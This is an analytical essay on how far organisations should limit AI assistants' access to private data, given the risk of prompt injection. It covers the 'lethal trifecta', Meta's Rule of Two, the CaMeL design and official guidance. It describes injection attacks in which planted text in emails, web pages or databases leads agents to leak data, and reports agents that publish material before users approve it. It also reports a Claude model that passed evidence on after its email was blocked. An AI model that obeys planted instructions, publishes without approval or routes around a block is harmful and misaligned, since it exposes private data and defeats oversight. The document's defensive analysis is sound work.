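However carefully an organisation tests a model after fine-tuning it, some rate of failure remains, and the organisation has to decide how much a failure may expose. The case for limiting what the model can reach has three premises:

1. Anything a model can read can affect what it writes and does.
2. Preference tuning makes disclosure rarer but doesn't bring the rate to zero.
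3. People who are not entitled to the data can write into the model's context or see its output.

If all three are true, the organisation should set the model's access so that a failure exposes only what those people may already see.

### How far the premises hold

The premise about reading comes close to describing how the software works, since every token in the context is an input to every token the model produces. Conversely, a file that never enters the context cannot leak from it.

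Better training could one day make tuned models leak data or take harmful actions too rarely to matter, but an organisation would find that hard to confirm. Testers would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, and the result would cover only attacks like the ones they tried.

Most disagreements about access should be about whether outsiders can reach the model, which depends on the deployment. If a payroll manager runs a model on the payroll from a computer with no network connection and reads the output herself, the argument is no reason to withhold the payroll. If the same model also reads a mailbox, anyone who knows the address can add text to its context.

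A formula makes the conclusion more exact. Let $D$ be the data the assistant can reach in a session, $R$ everyone who could receive some of it if the model behaved as badly as its tools allow, and $V(p)$ what person $p$ may see. The organisation should then ensure that

$$D \subseteq \bigcap_{p \in R} V(p)$$

Everyone who could receive output from the assistant must be entitled to see all the data it can access. If the assistant can email any address, the set of possible recipients $R$ includes everyone, so the accessible data $D$ should contain only public information. If it can only show text to the manager who asked, $D$ can include everything she is allowed to see.

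Actions need a separate rule, because their risk depends on who can write to the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends a rule from an online discussion. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the company cannot order a payment, so an assistant that has just read the stranger's email should not be able to order one either.

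The premises show that a failure can happen, but not that its harm would outweigh the benefit of giving the model access. Whether it would depends on the data and on how the organisation has set up the assistant.

### An assistant with personnel files, a mailbox and web access

Suppose a personnel department gives its assistant the files of 2,000 employees, the department's mailbox and access to the web. Over a year, outsiders send it 500 messages with planted instructions, each with a 0.2% chance of taking control. That is the rate Anthropic measured for single attempts against Claude Opus 5. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

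$$1-(1-0.002)^{500} \approx 63\%$$

This figure depends heavily on assuming independence. If the successes all fell in one set-up out of 28, as in the earlier illustration for Opus 5, 500 messages would almost certainly break that set-up and would never break the rest. An organisation that didn't know whether it had the vulnerable set-up would face a risk of about 3.6%. The 0.2% also comes from attacks that had worked in a competition. Most hostile email is probably cruder, but an attacker who studies this department could do better.

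Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an assistant is dangerous when it can access private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker who can get such an assistant to read their text can try to make it send out the private data.

Some of the assistant's tools supply more than one of these properties. The mailbox supplies all three, because it holds private correspondence, accepts messages from strangers and can send replies. Web access supplies two, because a page can contain hostile text and a request for a page can carry data in its address. The table shows what happens when the department removes different capabilities.

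| Capability removed | Chance that at least one of the 500 emails takes control | What the assistant could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | All 2,000 files and the mailbox |
| Personnel files | 63% | The mailbox, including any personnel matters discussed in it |
| Web access | 63% | All 2,000 files and the mailbox, by email |
| The whole mailbox | None, though hostile web pages remain | All 2,000 files, through web requests |
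| Sending email, and web access | 63% | Nothing directly, but it could show its user a link that sends data out when clicked |
| Reading email from outside, and web access | None, unless a colleague forwards hostile text | Anything it sends by mistake |

Removing any single tool still leaves the assistant some way to leak private data. The department gets much more protection by removing either the assistant's ability to send data out or its access to text written by strangers, and each change requires restricting two tools.

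The table also assumes that the assistant can open every file. Suppose instead that it can open only the files its user may see. If the user is a line manager with access to 12 files, a takeover is just as likely but exposes 12 files instead of 2,000. To reduce the expected number of exposed files as much through training alone, a developer would have to cut the success rate from 0.2% to about one in 130,000. The restriction doesn't reduce exposure when the user is the head of personnel, who may see all 2,000 files.

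### Objections

Measured attack rates are falling, but attackers can offset the improvement by sending more messages. At 0.5%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.8, the chance of at least one success in 500 messages would have been 92% instead of 63%. Cutting the rate behind the 63% figure by another factor of ten would bring the chance below 10%, but sending ten times as many messages would cancel that gain. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

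Organisations trust employees with files even though employees sometimes forward the wrong attachment or fall for fraudulent emails, which is a good reason not to demand a leak rate of zero from an assistant. But organisations also limit what each employee can open, so the comparison supports giving an assistant about as much access as a person doing the same job. An assistant that serves a thousand people and holds all their permissions at once has more access than almost any employee. Its failures are also more likely to repeat, because the same text may work on every copy of a model, whereas an email that fools one accountant may not fool the next. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider threat that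 has legitimate access and appears to be working normally.

A more technical objection is that outer safeguards catch most of what training misses. If a detector stopped 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the chance of a takeover in the example would fall from 63% to about 5%. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that advertise such figures, and considers 95% a failing grade in web application security. Most of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested let more than 90% of adaptive attacks through, and at 90% the chance of a takeover would still be 59%. Permissions and network limits are also outer safeguards, and they don't depend on recognising an attack, but anyone who relies on them has already accepted the case for limiting access.

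Under this argument, the head of personnel can use a model on every personnel file, provided that the session contains no text from strangers and has no way to send data out. The strongest objection to withholding data is that an assistant cannot answer questions about files it cannot open. That objection applies only to tasks that need private data, outside text and a way to send data out together, such as replying to job applicants after comparing them with current staff.

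How much these objections matter depends on what a leak would cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that giving the model access to either an internal phone list or the personnel archive would save the department $50,000 of work a year. Exposing the phone list would cost $2,000, and exposing the archive would cost $5 million. With a 63% chance of exposure, the expected loss is about $1,300 a year for the phone list and $3.2 million for the archive. The department should connect the phone list without much further thought, and all four objections succeed for data like this. For the archive, even the 5% chance of exposure with a good detector means an expected loss of about $240,000 a year. Access to the archive would break even only if about one hostile message in 50,000 succeeded.

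At the failure rates measured so far, an organisation therefore can't justify open access to high-value data by arguing that the rates are falling, that employees leak data too, or that detectors are available. The objection about cost still applies to such data, but only where a valuable task needs the dangerous combination. In those cases the organisation has to choose among measures, none of which covers every risk.

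### Limits on what the assistant can open

With permission-aware retrieval, the search software checks what the user may see before it loads any document into the context. A common mistake is to run the search under an administrator's account and rely on the model to withhold what the user may not see. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings instead of only the user's. They also warn against checking permissions only at start-up. The software should check them at every request, because people change jobs and attackers can exploit an old approval.

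This measure is only as good as the permissions. If a company has let all its staff open a folder of old disciplinary letters, the assistant will find the letters much faster than a curious employee would. The measure also controls access only for the person who asks, even though other people may see the answer. When a manager has a summary posted to a team channel, the whole team is in $R$. The measure doesn't cover records that the organisation has used for fine-tuning, because a model's weights have no access list.

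Least privilege extends the same idea to actions. An assistant that only answers questions about leave needs only read access to one table, and its credentials can expire when the task ends. In a scenario from the joint guidance, an organisation gives an update agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, even though the insider's do not. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into acting for them.

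Rusu (2026), in *Un fișier-capcană poate determina agenții AI să divulge datele firmei*, points out that a planted instruction can only abuse permissions the company has already granted. Least privilege reduces those permissions, but the agent can still misuse the ones it keeps. For example, an agent that can only read a contract and report on it could leave out the unfavourable clauses.

### Meta's Rule of Two

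Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data out, so the rule also covers an attack that deletes records without stealing them.

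Meta applies the rule to several hypothetical agents. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so it has to ask before it books anything. A research assistant can read and contact any website, so it runs in a browser without the user's logged-in accounts. A coding agent works on production systems, so it reads only material from authors the company trusts. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For example, it might search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This change has to be one-way, because hostile text from the web may still be in the context.

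Meta states that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. The rule allows an agent to have private data and a way to send it out, as long as the agent reads nothing untrusted. Cyberhaven's agents met these conditions and still published confidential material in most runs. An organisation that follows the rule still needs some control over what its agents send.

The label "trustworthy" can also be wrong. An agent that reads email only from colleagues will read hostile text if a colleague forwards it or an attacker sends it from a colleague's hijacked account.

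### Separating the plan from untrusted data

In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a different approach, a system called CaMeL. It lets an agent work with untrusted text but keeps that text away from the model that decides what to do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a manager asks for a summary of the morning's email, with a copy sent to her deputy.

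1. A planning model sees only her request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has it summarised and sends the summary to the deputy.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the summary.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It tracks where each piece of data came from and checks each use of a tool against the organisation's policies.

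If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the payroll file, only the second model reads it. That model cannot forward anything, and the program has no step that opens that file. The protection comes from the system's structure, so it holds even if the planted text completely fools the second model.

The attacker can still influence the data that passes through a valid plan. A planted instruction could make the summary false. If the plan is to pay an invoice once an email confirms delivery, a false confirmation triggers the payment. CaMeL's policies can block some of these attacks, for example by preventing private data from being sent to anyone not authorised to see it, but the organisation has to write them.

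*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use (2026)* describes a related design that narrows this gap. Its second model can answer only with a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, and the user has to approve any free text. The model can still wrongly answer yes, so the paper's system also checks such answers against trusted evidence.

#### Agents that give instructions to other agents

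CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The messaging agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address, following an instruction the researchers had planted in the database. The coordinator had included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treats everything in a request as trusted input from its user.

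One proposed remedy is to pass data between agents through a separate channel that the next planning model never reads. On a benchmark of multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channel. The tests used CaMeL without any data policies, so these figures do not show how well policies would stop theft through a valid plan. The 0.2% may also understate the risk when an attacker knows how an organisation's agents are connected.

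#### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL agents complete fewer tasks because the planning model has to plan every step without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their separate channel reduced task completion further, but the reduction tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest ones. The problem is harder when the next step depends on instructions inside a document, such as a configuration file the user wants the agent to follow. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents (2026)*, 34 of 41 published defences cannot handle such tasks.

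Running costs also rise. *Indirect Prompt Injections (2025)* reports that, with a 2024 GPT-4o model, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median task. For agents that operate a computer, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too (2026)* reports a total cost of $5.40 for 17 tasks, or $11.57 with an added check on the structure of web pages. These sums are small compared with the cost of leaking a personnel archive, so the lost tasks are likely to matter more.

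A simplified version of CaMeL may have the drawbacks of the full system without its protection. *INFUSE (2026)* tested a gate that fixed the rules from the user's request alone, as CaMeL does, but left out the second model and the rest of the system. It also tested a version of Progent, which restricts an agent's privileges. Neither clearly reduced attacks, and Progent cut task completion by 64–75% on three of the four models on which this was measured. These results apply only to the researchers' own adaptations, but they are a good reason to ask a vendor which parts of CaMeL a "CaMeL-style" product includes.

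### Limits on outgoing data and human approval

Willison observes that when researchers report a leak through prompt injection, vendors usually fix it by closing the route that the data took. An organisation can close such routes in advance by restricting email to approved recipients, blocking connections to unknown websites and stopping the assistant's answers from loading outside images. Meta suggests that an agent should visit only web addresses that a trusted source returned, because an agent can hide data in an address it builds itself.

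Willison describes a case in which such limits failed. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a web page that looked like a technical guide. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and used its browser to send them to a site where the attacker could read them. The browser had a list of permitted sites, but the list included that site by default.

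Even a stricter list of permitted sites would not have stopped the leak of screenshots that Glow found, because the coding agents posted them on GitHub, which the organisations using the agents already relied on. An agent can leak data through any permitted site where it can publish. A blocked agent may also find another route, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it passed evidence to a junior employee after the software had stopped its email.

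Human approval can cover some of these gaps if software holds the exact message or file until a person has checked it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. When Cyberhaven's agents made that decision themselves, they often published before the user had replied.

Approval still depends on the reviewer's attention. If a reviewer stopped nine out of ten harmful messages in the personnel example, the chance of a leak would fall from 63% to about 10%. A reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless requests for every harmful one may do much worse, and Meta lists users blindly confirming a warning as one way its rule can fail. Approval therefore works best for a small number of consequential actions, such as sending a personnel file outside the company. Reviewing the agent's activity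 afterwards is no easier, as Dziemian and colleagues note that the logs of an agent's tool use are often too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance from the UK and its partners treats a model's training as only one layer of protection. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do, and logs detailed enough to reveal failed attempts. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

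The joint guidance of May 2026 is stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Read literally, that rules out the personnel assistant in every configuration. The argument from premises would allow some configurations, such as a session in which a manager entitled to see the files reads them with no outside text present and no way to send anything. But a small organisation can follow the stricter advice without working out who might write to or receive data from each session. The stricter advice also guards against harms other than disclosure, such as an agent deleting records by mistake.

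In August 2026, after several incidents with AI agents, the NCSC published interim advice covering higher-risk deployments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. It recommended running higher-risk agents in robust sandboxes, with network connections denied by default where possible. It also recommended giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, and making sure staff could halt it immediately. The NCSC was still developing formal guidance to replace this advice.

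The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already includes least privilege in SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) reports that NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI through "overlays", sets of controls tailored to a particular kind of system. According to *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (Vaughan, 2026), these will include overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, expected between late 2026 and 2027. The overlays should give auditors something more definite to check than the UK's design advice. Until they are published, organisations have to work out for themselves how the existing controls apply to an agent.

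Vaughan reports that in NIST's tests, new attacks hijacked agents 81% of the time, compared with 11% for older attacks, and that allowing 25 attempts raised success from 57% to 80%. These are historical results for a 2024 model. The rise with repeated attempts is far smaller than it would be if the attempts were independent, so here too the risk must have varied widely between tasks. To check its controls, an organisation therefore needs to attack its own assistant repeatedly, with the tools and permissions the assistant will have in use.
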